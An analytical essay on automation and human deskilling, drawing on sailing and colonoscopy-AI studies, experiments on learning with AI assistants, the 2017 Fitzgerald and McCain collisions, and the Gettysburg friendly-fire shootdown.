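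In *How Does Digital Navigation on Sailboats Affect Spatial Abilities at Sea?*, Müller-Plath did take the aids away, although her participants were recreational sailors. In the first of three experiments, 12 people sailed in unfamiliar waters on the Baltic coast, using paper charts one day and electronic charts another, and then drew the area from memory. Their drawings scored 73 out of 100 after using paper charts and 55 after using electronic ones. They remembered the route equally well either way, but recalled buoys and shallow water much less well after using the electronic chart.

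In a simulator, eight other sailors navigated almost perfectly with an electronic chart on a tablet, scoring 98, compared with 81 on paper. The experimenters then told them that the tablet had crashed or the paper chart had fallen overboard. Sailors who had been using the tablet then scored 73, and those who had been using paper scored 83. With so few sailors, this difference could easily be due to chance.

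A third experiment, with 20 people, found a clearer difference. Müller-Plath randomly assigned them to plan routes on paper or on a tablet, then had them all steer from memory. The groups did equally well at the start of each route. Later on, the paper group scored 89 and the tablet group scored 66, although the tablet group's drawings of the area were no worse.

Because assignment was random, the tablet very probably caused that difference. But the difference arose within a single session, so it can't be the decay of a skill built up over years. The sailors seem to have taken in less about the route because the tablet did more of the planning. This fits Bainbridge's point that someone who has not been doing the work lacks a picture of the current situation. In the Baltic experiment, sailors who had used electronic charts for longer lost more by using them, which could reflect a lasting change.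 However, they had chosen their own habits, and the researcher picked out this pattern from many possible ones in a group of only 12.

Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, simulated a coastal trading vessel and questioned the person at the helm during the trip. Both the autopilot and a heavy workload made people less aware of the ship's situation. The two effects added up, so using the autopilot did not help busy helmsmen keep track of what was going on.

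A Newcastle University experiment shows how easily a watchkeeper can miss a fault. In *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), 30 qualified officers and 30 cadets each kept watch for half an hour in a bridge simulator while filling in paperwork. After twelve and a half minutes, the gyrocompass began to drift, and the autopilot followed it off course by one degree a minute. The main display still showed the ordered heading, but a second gyrocompass showed the true one. Only 18 of the 60 noticed the problem, and three fully diagnosed it. All the cadets had at least a year at sea, and most were about to qualify, so few of the failures can be due to forgotten skills. The experiment had no group steering by hand, so it can't show how much of the inattention the autopilot caused.

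### Doctors before and after AI

Colonoscopy is a better setting for measuring skill over time because clinics record what doctors find. The doctor checks the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and after the centers introduced AI. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the change, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients examined afterwards on days when the AI was off. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients'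 age and sex.

This study has measurements $A_1$ and $A_2$ but no doctors who worked without AI throughout. This is a serious gap because the centers also changed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, during the second period. The centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations almost doubled. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

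The results with the AI on add to this doubt. The same centers found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced, although a review of 20 randomized trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the patients had changed or the doctors were looking less carefully even with the AI's help.

If AI did cause the fall, a more likely explanation than ordinary forgetting is that the doctors had started to expect help and paid less attention on the days they did not get it. Forgetting is unlikely because they had an average of almost 28 years' experience and were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was looking for polyps too.

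Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether the loss lasts. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

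| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days between AI days |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate barely changed. The results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. They seemed to keep some of that improvement afterwards, but the remaining gain disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctors had done the examinations.

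Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. This would reconcile the two studies, and it fits inattention better than a decay in skill. But the Norwegian study also lacked a group that never used AI, and the less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that result "a reassuring signal".

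### Learning with AI help

Experiments with chatbots and similar assistants mostly test whether people learn a skill in the first place. Researchers can run them in a few hours and assign participants at random, so these experiments provide much stronger evidence about cause than the studies of working pilots and doctors.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, 191 of them with an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning. On three further problems, the people who had used it did worse and gave up more easily than those who had worked alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts the harm at about 0.42 standard deviations across trials with 1,222 people, mostly among those who asked for solutions instead of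 hints. That is a moderate effect, but losing an assistant mid-task may also annoy people or throw them off, and a test a few minutes later can't separate this from poorer learning.

The same overview describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish the work significantly faster. The overview also reports the opposite result from Contractor and Reyes (2026), whose supervised trial with 211 people found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later.

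How people used the assistant may explain the difference. Contractor and Reyes found the gains mainly among people who asked it to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern. However, participants chose how to use the AI, and the more motivated ones may have asked for explanations and also learned more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same weakness. People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Those who asked may have done so because they found the puzzles harder.

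Longer-term evidence is less conclusive about cause. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes a study by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose and their scores on closed-book exams fell. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI were doing the homework.

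Guidance from a machine can also help people learn a physical skill. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practiced stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. In tests without the guidance, they did better than a control group, including on six key measures at the end. These trainees still made every stitch themselves, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for the answer to a fraction problem does none of the work.

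### What helps people keep their skills

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. The idea is popular, but the evidence for it is thin. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between pilots' recent practice and how well they flew by hand, but so few of the pilots practiced without any aids that the study was unlikely to detect one. The Polish doctors often worked without AI, because it was off on many days, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused that decline, doing some of the work unaided is not enough to keep people attentive when they work without it. To test scheduled practice properly, an airline or shipping company would have to randomly assign some crews to it and compare their unaided skills with those of other crews a year later.

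Where manual control is impractical, Bainbridge recommended simulators. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. She also warned that simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general strategies and surprise the trainees.

The results from the 747 simulator support that warning. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the faults no better than the others. The researchers suspect that airlines have pilots rehearse a few familiar failures, and that pilots learn little from this beyond how to recognize those failures.

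Training people to watch the automation more critically has shown more promise. Before the Newcastle exercise, half of the participants saw a five-minute video about staying aware of the situation and not trusting automation too much. The other half saw one about how autopilots, electronic charts and radar work. In the first group, 15 of 30 noticed the drifting compass, compared with 3 of 30 in the second. This is a large difference, but people who have just been warned about trusting automation will naturally suspect the autopilot, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted even a day. Every participant saw one of the two videos, so it is also unclear how much the first one helped and whether the second did harm.

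An alarm helped few people notice the fault in the Newcastle exercise, although Bainbridge thought alarms essential for catching rare faults. It sounded when the ship had strayed too far from its track, but only 9 of the 51 people who had not yet noticed the fault then did so. Other alarms had been sounding every five minutes, which probably led them to ignore this one.

Designers can also leave part of the task to the person. The best evidence comes from a high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), also summarized in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*. Students with unrestricted AI did better in practice than students without it, but worse afterwards when they worked on their own. A version of the AI designed to support learning largely removed the harm. The evidence from the sailors on the Baltic is weaker. Those who still plotted courses and positions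 on paper charts on their own trips became more aware of their situation when they used an electronic chart, while those who didn't became less aware.

Leaving work to people hurts performance when they are already busy. Bainbridge described experiments in which people controlled a single, simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She therefore thought computer help was best saved for times of heavy workload. A ship's crew would then practice in quiet waters and get help in crowded ones, provided everyone on watch knows which tasks the computer has taken over.

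## Whether automation cost these crews their skills

Automation can have cost the crews of the Fitzgerald and the McCain their skills only if they once had those skills, let machines do the work for long enough to get rusty, and then made mistakes because of it. The same mistakes could have other explanations. More than one can be true, but each would leave different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence to expect if it is right |
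|---|---|
| Skills lost through disuse | The crew once did the task well, left it to a machine for months or years, and then failed at it by hand |
| Skills never acquired | People failed at tasks nobody had taught them, including people who had only just qualified |
| Distrust of automatic functions | Crews switched functions off and then lacked the information or safeguards those functions would have given them |
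| Controls whose state was hard to see | Several people misread the same control at once, and crews on other ships had trouble with it too |

### Skills lost through disuse

Neither crew was leaving the job to a computer. Both had switched off automatic tracking on their main surface radar, and the McCain's crew had taken the ship off autopilot 48 minutes before the collision. These facts count against the simplest version of the claim, which is that the crews had come to depend on automatic functions and could not cope without them.

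The Fitzgerald's crew was used to working without the automatic tracker. Lieutenant Commander Furqan, who left the ship before the collision, already knew it was unreliable. The sailors in the CIC therefore had more practice at tracking ships by hand than a crew that relied on the radar to do it. They still had the skill, since the petty officer who pressed a button 1,000 times an hour kept up with his four or five ships, but he and his supervisors did not look for the others or ask how close any of them would pass.

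This doesn't rule out every kind of skill loss. On a naval console, the computer usually works out another ship's course and speed from the marks the operator makes, so a sailor can track ships by hand without doing any geometry. The Fitzgerald's sailors could have stayed in practice at marking contacts and still forgotten how to use a maneuvering board.

The McCain's crew used automatic tracking and the autopilot until about 04:36, so they had less recent practice at steering by hand. Bainbridge would expect trouble soon after such a change. But the crew steered by hand for about 44 minutes before the steering moved to the wrong station, which is longer than the plant operators she described took to get a feel for a process. The helmsman was struggling by then, but he was doing two jobs and dealing with a current. He had also been qualified for only seven weeks, so he could not have lost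 the skill through years of relying on an autopilot. Poor steering did not turn the ship toward the tanker either, because his wheel no longer controlled the rudders when the ship turned.

The switch away from the autopilot is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, because the sailors still depended on a computerized system. In backup manual mode, they steered through computerized consoles, and the software determined which wheel worked.

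The best evidence of disuse comes from long maintenance periods, when sailors get no practice at driving their ship, whether or not it is automated. Three of the four ships in the 2017 accidents had recently come out of such a period, and the US Navy's review team judged that crews who go straight back to sea afterwards are more vulnerable to lapses in proficiency and basic safety. The Fitzgerald spent eight months in the yard, while the pilots tested by Mengelkoch and colleagues had forgotten procedures after a four-month break.

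The review team acknowledged the objection that historical data did not link long maintenance periods to later accidents, and replied that other factors might have prevented accidents in the past. That is possible, but one could defend almost any suspected cause the same way. The Navy's older statistics are also unreliable. In 2013 senior leaders were told in a safety briefing that there was no apparent correlation between training and accidents, and the review team found that crude analysis had produced misleading trends.

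### Skills never acquired

There is much stronger evidence that many of the sailors had never learned what they needed to know. The Navy's schools did not adequately teach radar operators to tune a surface-search radar, and the McCain's qualification standards did not cover the transfer of controls that went wrong. The helmsman, the lee helmsman, the boatswain's mate and the officer of the deck had all qualified on the McCain in the three months before the collision, so they had had little time to forget how its controls worked.

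The McCain's crew could not easily have taught themselves either. While the Comprehensive Review was under way, Navy engineers were examining the ship's steering and navigation system. Their interim findings included gaps in the procedures for the type of control transfer the crew had attempted, and in the training the Navy recommended and required for the new consoles.

The US Navy's review team found a similar gap between enlisted sailors' basic training and the control systems they had to operate. On some ships, technicians stood by on the bridge during demanding operations to make up for this gap. Those crews evidently did not expect ordinary watchstanders to cope if the controls failed.

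According to MarineLink, a maritime news site, the Navy's stated causes include "insufficient proficiency and knowledge of the systems" among the people operating the McCain's steering and propulsion. This could describe people who had forgotten how the systems worked or people who had never learned, but the dates of their qualifications make the second far more likely.

Lack of knowledge explains less of what happened on the Fitzgerald's bridge. The officer of the deck knew she was supposed to talk to the CIC and call the captain, but she did neither. She admitted she should have talked to the CIC, and her orders specified when to call the captain. More instruction in those rules would not obviously have changed what she did, although more practice with a well-run CIC might have.

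### Distrust of automatic functions

Distrust of the automation explains the disabled functions better than dependence on it does. The Fitzgerald's sailors avoided a tracker that misbehaved and a laptop that crashed, and the McCain's captain preferred a steering mode with less help from the computers. The US Navy's Comprehensive Review reports that the McCain's watchstanders also disabled the connection between the SPS-73 radar and the Navy's electronic chart system, because radar data in heavy traffic could overload some versions of the system. They could still see the radar's contacts on a separate console, but no longer on the chart. The connection was therefore unreliable in heavy traffic, when it would have been most useful.

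Sailors on other ships had good reasons to be wary of the McCain's bridge system. After the Navy installed an earlier version, crews on eight of the first 12 ships immediately reported that they sometimes lost control of the throttles when they changed speed quickly. The fault was in how the control stations exchanged messages over the network, and the Navy needed nine months to fix it across the fleet.

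These crews were not opposed to automation in general. Some ships' crews bought commercial radars that combined automatic plotting, AIS and electronic charts on one console, although the Navy provided no training or spare parts for them and some interfered with the ship's other sensors. They presumably wanted automatic help with traffic and could not get it from the equipment they had.

Distrust of automation probably contributed more to the McCain collision than to the Fitzgerald collision. Because of it, the McCain's crew went without the two-person transfer of steering, a safeguard that would probably have prevented the accident. On the Fitzgerald, automatic tracking might have lost the Crystal's weak echo even if the crew had used it.

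Distrust and lost skill also call for different remedies. Crews that rely too heavily on a tracker need to practice without it, but crews that have switched it off because it doesn't work need it repaired. More practice by hand will leave these crews just as overloaded in heavy traffic.

### Controls whose state was hard to see

Several people on the McCain's bridge misread the same controls at the same time, as one would expect if the design was at fault. Sailors on other ships had trouble with these consoles too. Most watchstanders the US Navy's review team interviewed considered the touch screen unusable for controlling the throttles, so they used a trackball and buttons instead. They also said the displays of errors and faults were crowded and hard to interpret. Faults appeared so often that sailors came to treat them as normal.

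An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute cites the crowded display to argue that the Navy needs human factors engineering, the practice of designing equipment around what people can perceive and do. The article applies the complaint specifically to the McCain's steering display, while the review team wrote more narrowly about throttle controls and what sailors said about this type of console. This difference does not affect the article's argument.

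Two days after the Navy released its public report, Paradies (2017) argued in *Human Factors Issue in USS John S McCain Crash Not Specifically Identified* that the report contained enough detail to reveal a design problem in the steering system, but treated it mainly as a training problem. He is right about that report, but the Comprehensive Review, published at almost the same time, went much further. It found that the choice and arrangement of the controls, and the colors used to mark abnormal conditions, did not follow industry's best practices for safety-critical panels. The Navy's leading center for human factors engineering had not reviewed the bridge system during its modernization.

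Other analysts blame both design and training. Soule, in *HRO 9L Collision at Sea*, applies the psychologist James Reason's model of organizational accidents to the McCain. In Reason's model, weaknesses that managers and designers build into an organization can remain harmless for years until they combine with a mistake by someone on the spot. The model fits the McCain well because the confusing console, the incomplete manual and the lack of training all predated the moment when the captain ordered the throttles moved. It is less useful for deciding which weakness mattered most, because it allows for almost any number of them.

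One objection to blaming the design is that, as gCaptain points out, the system had operated for years without a major incident because sailors found ways to make do with it. This shows that the design alone was not enough to cause a collision, but accidental transfers may still have been common. In open water, the same mistake might have caused only a few minutes of confusion, and the Navy's surface force had only recently begun to require reports of near misses when the review team did its work.

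Hidden controls explain little about the Fitzgerald collision. Although sailors in the ship's combat information center could not tell that their radar was badly adjusted, the officers on the bridge could see the Crystal's lights.

### The best case for the claim

The strongest argument for skill loss concerns the maneuvering board, which sailors use to plot other ships' movements by hand. CIC teams on all four ships in the 2017 accidents failed to work out how close other ships would pass, and the Fitzgerald's teams failed despite direct orders to keep plots. A modern radar or AIS display can show another ship's course, speed and closest point of approach at once, so sailors have little reason to plot by hand on an ordinary night. With less practice, they are likely to become slower and less accurate at it.

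Navy plans could have made sailors in the combat information center (CIC) worse at advising the bridge. The Navy's concept for a destroyer bridge with a three-person team relied on combined electronic displays and little help from the CIC. If bridge teams stop needing advice from the CIC, sailors there get less practice at giving it. This could help explain why the CIC failed to advise the bridge on four ships. The poor relationship between two of the Fitzgerald's officers cannot explain all four failures.

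The US Navy's review team also warned about operators who have to make decisions with an "uncalibrated degree of trust in automation", meaning they trust a system more or less than its performance justifies. It added that even a change meant only to improve reliability can make the whole system of people and machines less reliable. These were general warnings about bridge design, and the team did not identify anyone on either destroyer who had lost a skill by trusting a machine.

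The main weakness in the argument that automation cost these crews their skills is that the Fitzgerald never had a reliable automated substitute for plotting by hand. Its bridge radar could not take in AIS data, its chart system locked up, and its main tracker was off. The crew had stopped plotting by hand anyway, which looks more like neglect than reliance on automation. Automation could still have played a part if the sailors had picked up the habit of not plotting on better-equipped ships, but nobody has published evidence of that.

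The claim is more plausible when applied to the Navy as a whole. An organization that expects technology to do a job may stop teaching people to do it, so the next generation never learns. The Navy cut crew sizes partly because it expected automation to replace sailors' work, and this probably left fewer experienced sailors to teach the others. Automation's link to the training cuts is weaker, since the Navy justified closing its school for new officers partly as a way to save money.

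New equipment can also make a skill useless without anyone forgetting it. When Boeing introduced computer-mediated flight controls on the 777, it kept the conventional controls and their feel so that pilots' existing skills would carry over. The McCain's modernization replaced familiar throttles with a touch screen. Sailors who knew how to split steering and speed control between two people on the old equipment had to relearn the task, and the Navy did not make sure that they did. In this limited sense, some of the McCain's sailors lost a skill to automation, but practice on the old controls would not have preserved it.

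### Why investigators could not measure a loss

The investigators had no earlier scores for the people on watch. If a sailor scored 50 out of 100 on a plotting test after a collision, they could not tell from that score alone whether the sailor had dropped from 80 or had never scored above 50.

The investigators had only each watch team's performance on one night, when the team was tired and some of its equipment was faulty, so they lacked even that later score. The Navy's 2018 test of officers of the deck was more carefully controlled, but it also measured each officer only once.

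An earlier score for the ship would not have shown whether individual sailors had lost skills. Nearly 40 percent of the Fitzgerald's crew changed while it was in the repair yard, so a drop between two certifications could simply mean that less skilled sailors had replaced more skilled ones.

In the Fitzgerald's navigation assessment in February 2017, four months before the collision, assessors noted poor communication between the bridge and other stations. This is the nearest thing to an earlier measurement, and it suggests that the crew had never learned to communicate well together, although some of them could have lost the habit before or during the months in the shipyard.

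The Navy could also have tested for lost skill by giving the watchstanders a short refresher on the maneuvering board and comparing their progress with that of new sailors. People usually relearn something they have forgotten faster than beginners learn it. The comparison would have been imperfect, since experienced sailors may learn faster for other reasons, but a large difference would have been evidence of decay. None of the public reports describes such a test.

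### How air defense differs

Air defense teams work in the same combat information center as the sailors who track merchant ships, but the two jobs are different enough that the 2017 collisions are weak evidence of how well an air defense team keeps its skills.

The Fitzgerald's watch teams had 20 minutes to deal with a ship whose lights they could see. An air defense team may have to identify a fast object too far away to see in a minute or less. Working by hand is often too slow, so the team has to rely much more on automation and seldom gets to practice on real attacks. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies more directly to air defense than to the 2017 collisions.

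However, the Navy gives air defense more attention than it gives bridge work. The US Navy's review team found that, because the service is "warfare oriented", it designed combat information centers through a rigorous and consistent process that it did not apply to bridges. An air defense team should therefore be less likely than a bridge team to fail because nobody thought its job important enough to teach.

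### The Gettysburg shoots down a Navy jet

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two Navy F/A-18F jets that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea during a Houthi attack. The cruiser was in charge of air defense for the carrier and its escorts. The first missile hit its target after the two crew members had ejected, and rescuers recovered both. The second passed one to two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

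The Navy released its investigation a year later with heavy redactions. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page document in which investigators blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failing equipment. The Gettysburg had two main electronic ways to recognize a friendly jet. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, and Link 16 is a radio network that lets ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. Both had been failing on and off for weeks, and Link 16 went down for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown. The people on watch did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, and investigators attributed their mistake partly to "expectation and false belief" that both systems worked.

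Several other things went wrong at the same time. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a new watch was taking over in the CIC while a helicopter landing forced the cruiser to reduce its SPY-1 radar coverage. A Navy radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble. The Gettysburg's crew had not helped plan that night's airstrikes, and members of the watch team did not know when the jets were due back. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. When the two jets appeared as unknown contacts, the team mistook them for cruise missiles.

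The hidden IFF fault was dangerous because it changed what a missing reply meant. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, shows by how much:

$$\frac{P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{no reply})}{P(\text{friendly} \mid \text{no reply})} = \frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{friendly})} \times \frac{P(\text{no reply} \mid \text{hostile})}{P(\text{no reply} \mid \text{friendly})}$$

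Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an unknown contact is ten times as likely to be friendly as hostile, and that a working IFF system fails to get a reply from 2 percent of friendly aircraft. Hostile missiles never reply. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that the contact is hostile by 50, which raises the probability from about 9 percent to 83 percent. If the system is completely broken, it gets no reply from friendly aircraft either, and the probability stays at 9 percent. The Gettysburg's faults were intermittent, so the correct probability was somewhere between the two, but the team reasoned as though the system worked.

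The watch team had other evidence that the aircraft were friendly. The investigators found that it should have recognized this from "multiple data points" (Washington Times, 2025). *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (Task & Purpose, 2025) reports their finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, but did not give the forceful backup they were trained and certified to give. The captain had lost track of the situation, and his CIC team could not help him recover. The investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

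The strike group's battle watch captain, the officer monitoring operations for its commander, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The delay probably mattered less than its length suggests, because the cruiser fired both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 Greenwich time. An order would have had to come almost at once to save even the second jet from attack. There was a better chance to prevent the shootdown before the first launch, when someone could have asked whether IFF was working and where the returning jets were.

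The training problem was largely a lack of practice with the rest of the strike group. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and the Navy had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of refueling ships. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, told Task & Purpose that the Gettysburg's watchstanders were not adequately trained or proficient. The published findings do not compare their skill with an earlier measurement, so again nobody can tell whether they had lost skills or lacked training.

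Accounts of the equipment's role conflict. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but the same article describes the IFF malfunction. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions training, backup and cohesion but no equipment faults. The investigation, as quoted by The War Zone, lists the condition of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances that led to the captain's decision. The investigation's account is more convincing, particularly because Navy officials said the IFF problem also affected other ships and that they had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

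The destroyers' sailors in 2017 switched off functions they did not trust. The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg made the opposite mistake and trusted systems that had stopped working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators found people at several levels had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That is evidence of misplaced trust, which can occur in highly skilled teams as well as in those whose skills have faded.

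The failures to share information about faults and to challenge a mistaken superior recurred after 2017. The Fitzgerald's sailors did not properly report a broken radar control, and the Gettysburg's did not properly report its IFF failures. This similarity does not depend on how much of the work was automated. In February 2025 the Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said, Egypt, and investigators compared the accident with those of 2017. The carrier was making 19 knots in crowded waters, much faster than planned. The investigators blamed the bridge team's poor use of its people and information, with fatigue as a contributing factor.

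### Aegis and Patriot crews

If trust matters as much as skill, how an organization teaches people to use automation could make a large difference. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the Navy does this with Aegis and how the Army does it with Patriot, a missile system that defends troops and bases on land. Both systems can identify contacts automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire without human input unless someone stops them.

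The Army's 2002 guidance for the Patriot missile system made automatic engagement the default because operators have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills instead of judgment. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot crews misidentified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person had confirmed the system's mistaken identification before it fired. Kahn and colleagues treat this as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it.

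The Navy leaned toward human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes still shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a bias against the automation, but they do not show that the crew saw the right information and rejected it. Their account fits a simpler explanation, that people under extreme stress misread a correct display.

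The comparison gives good reason to think that a service's rules and training affect how its crews use very similar machines. It cannot show which approach is safer, because it covers only a handful of disasters without counting how often each system worked correctly, and because the two services face different threats.

The Gettysburg incident, a month after the comparison appeared, complicates the contrast. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned Aegis crews that IFF "may be functioning improperly" and advised them to send aircraft to investigate a contact that did not reply. Under the manual, crews had to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short. The Navy had thus long taught skepticism about this equipment, yet the Gettysburg's crew did not know that their own set was malfunctioning when the two jets appeared.
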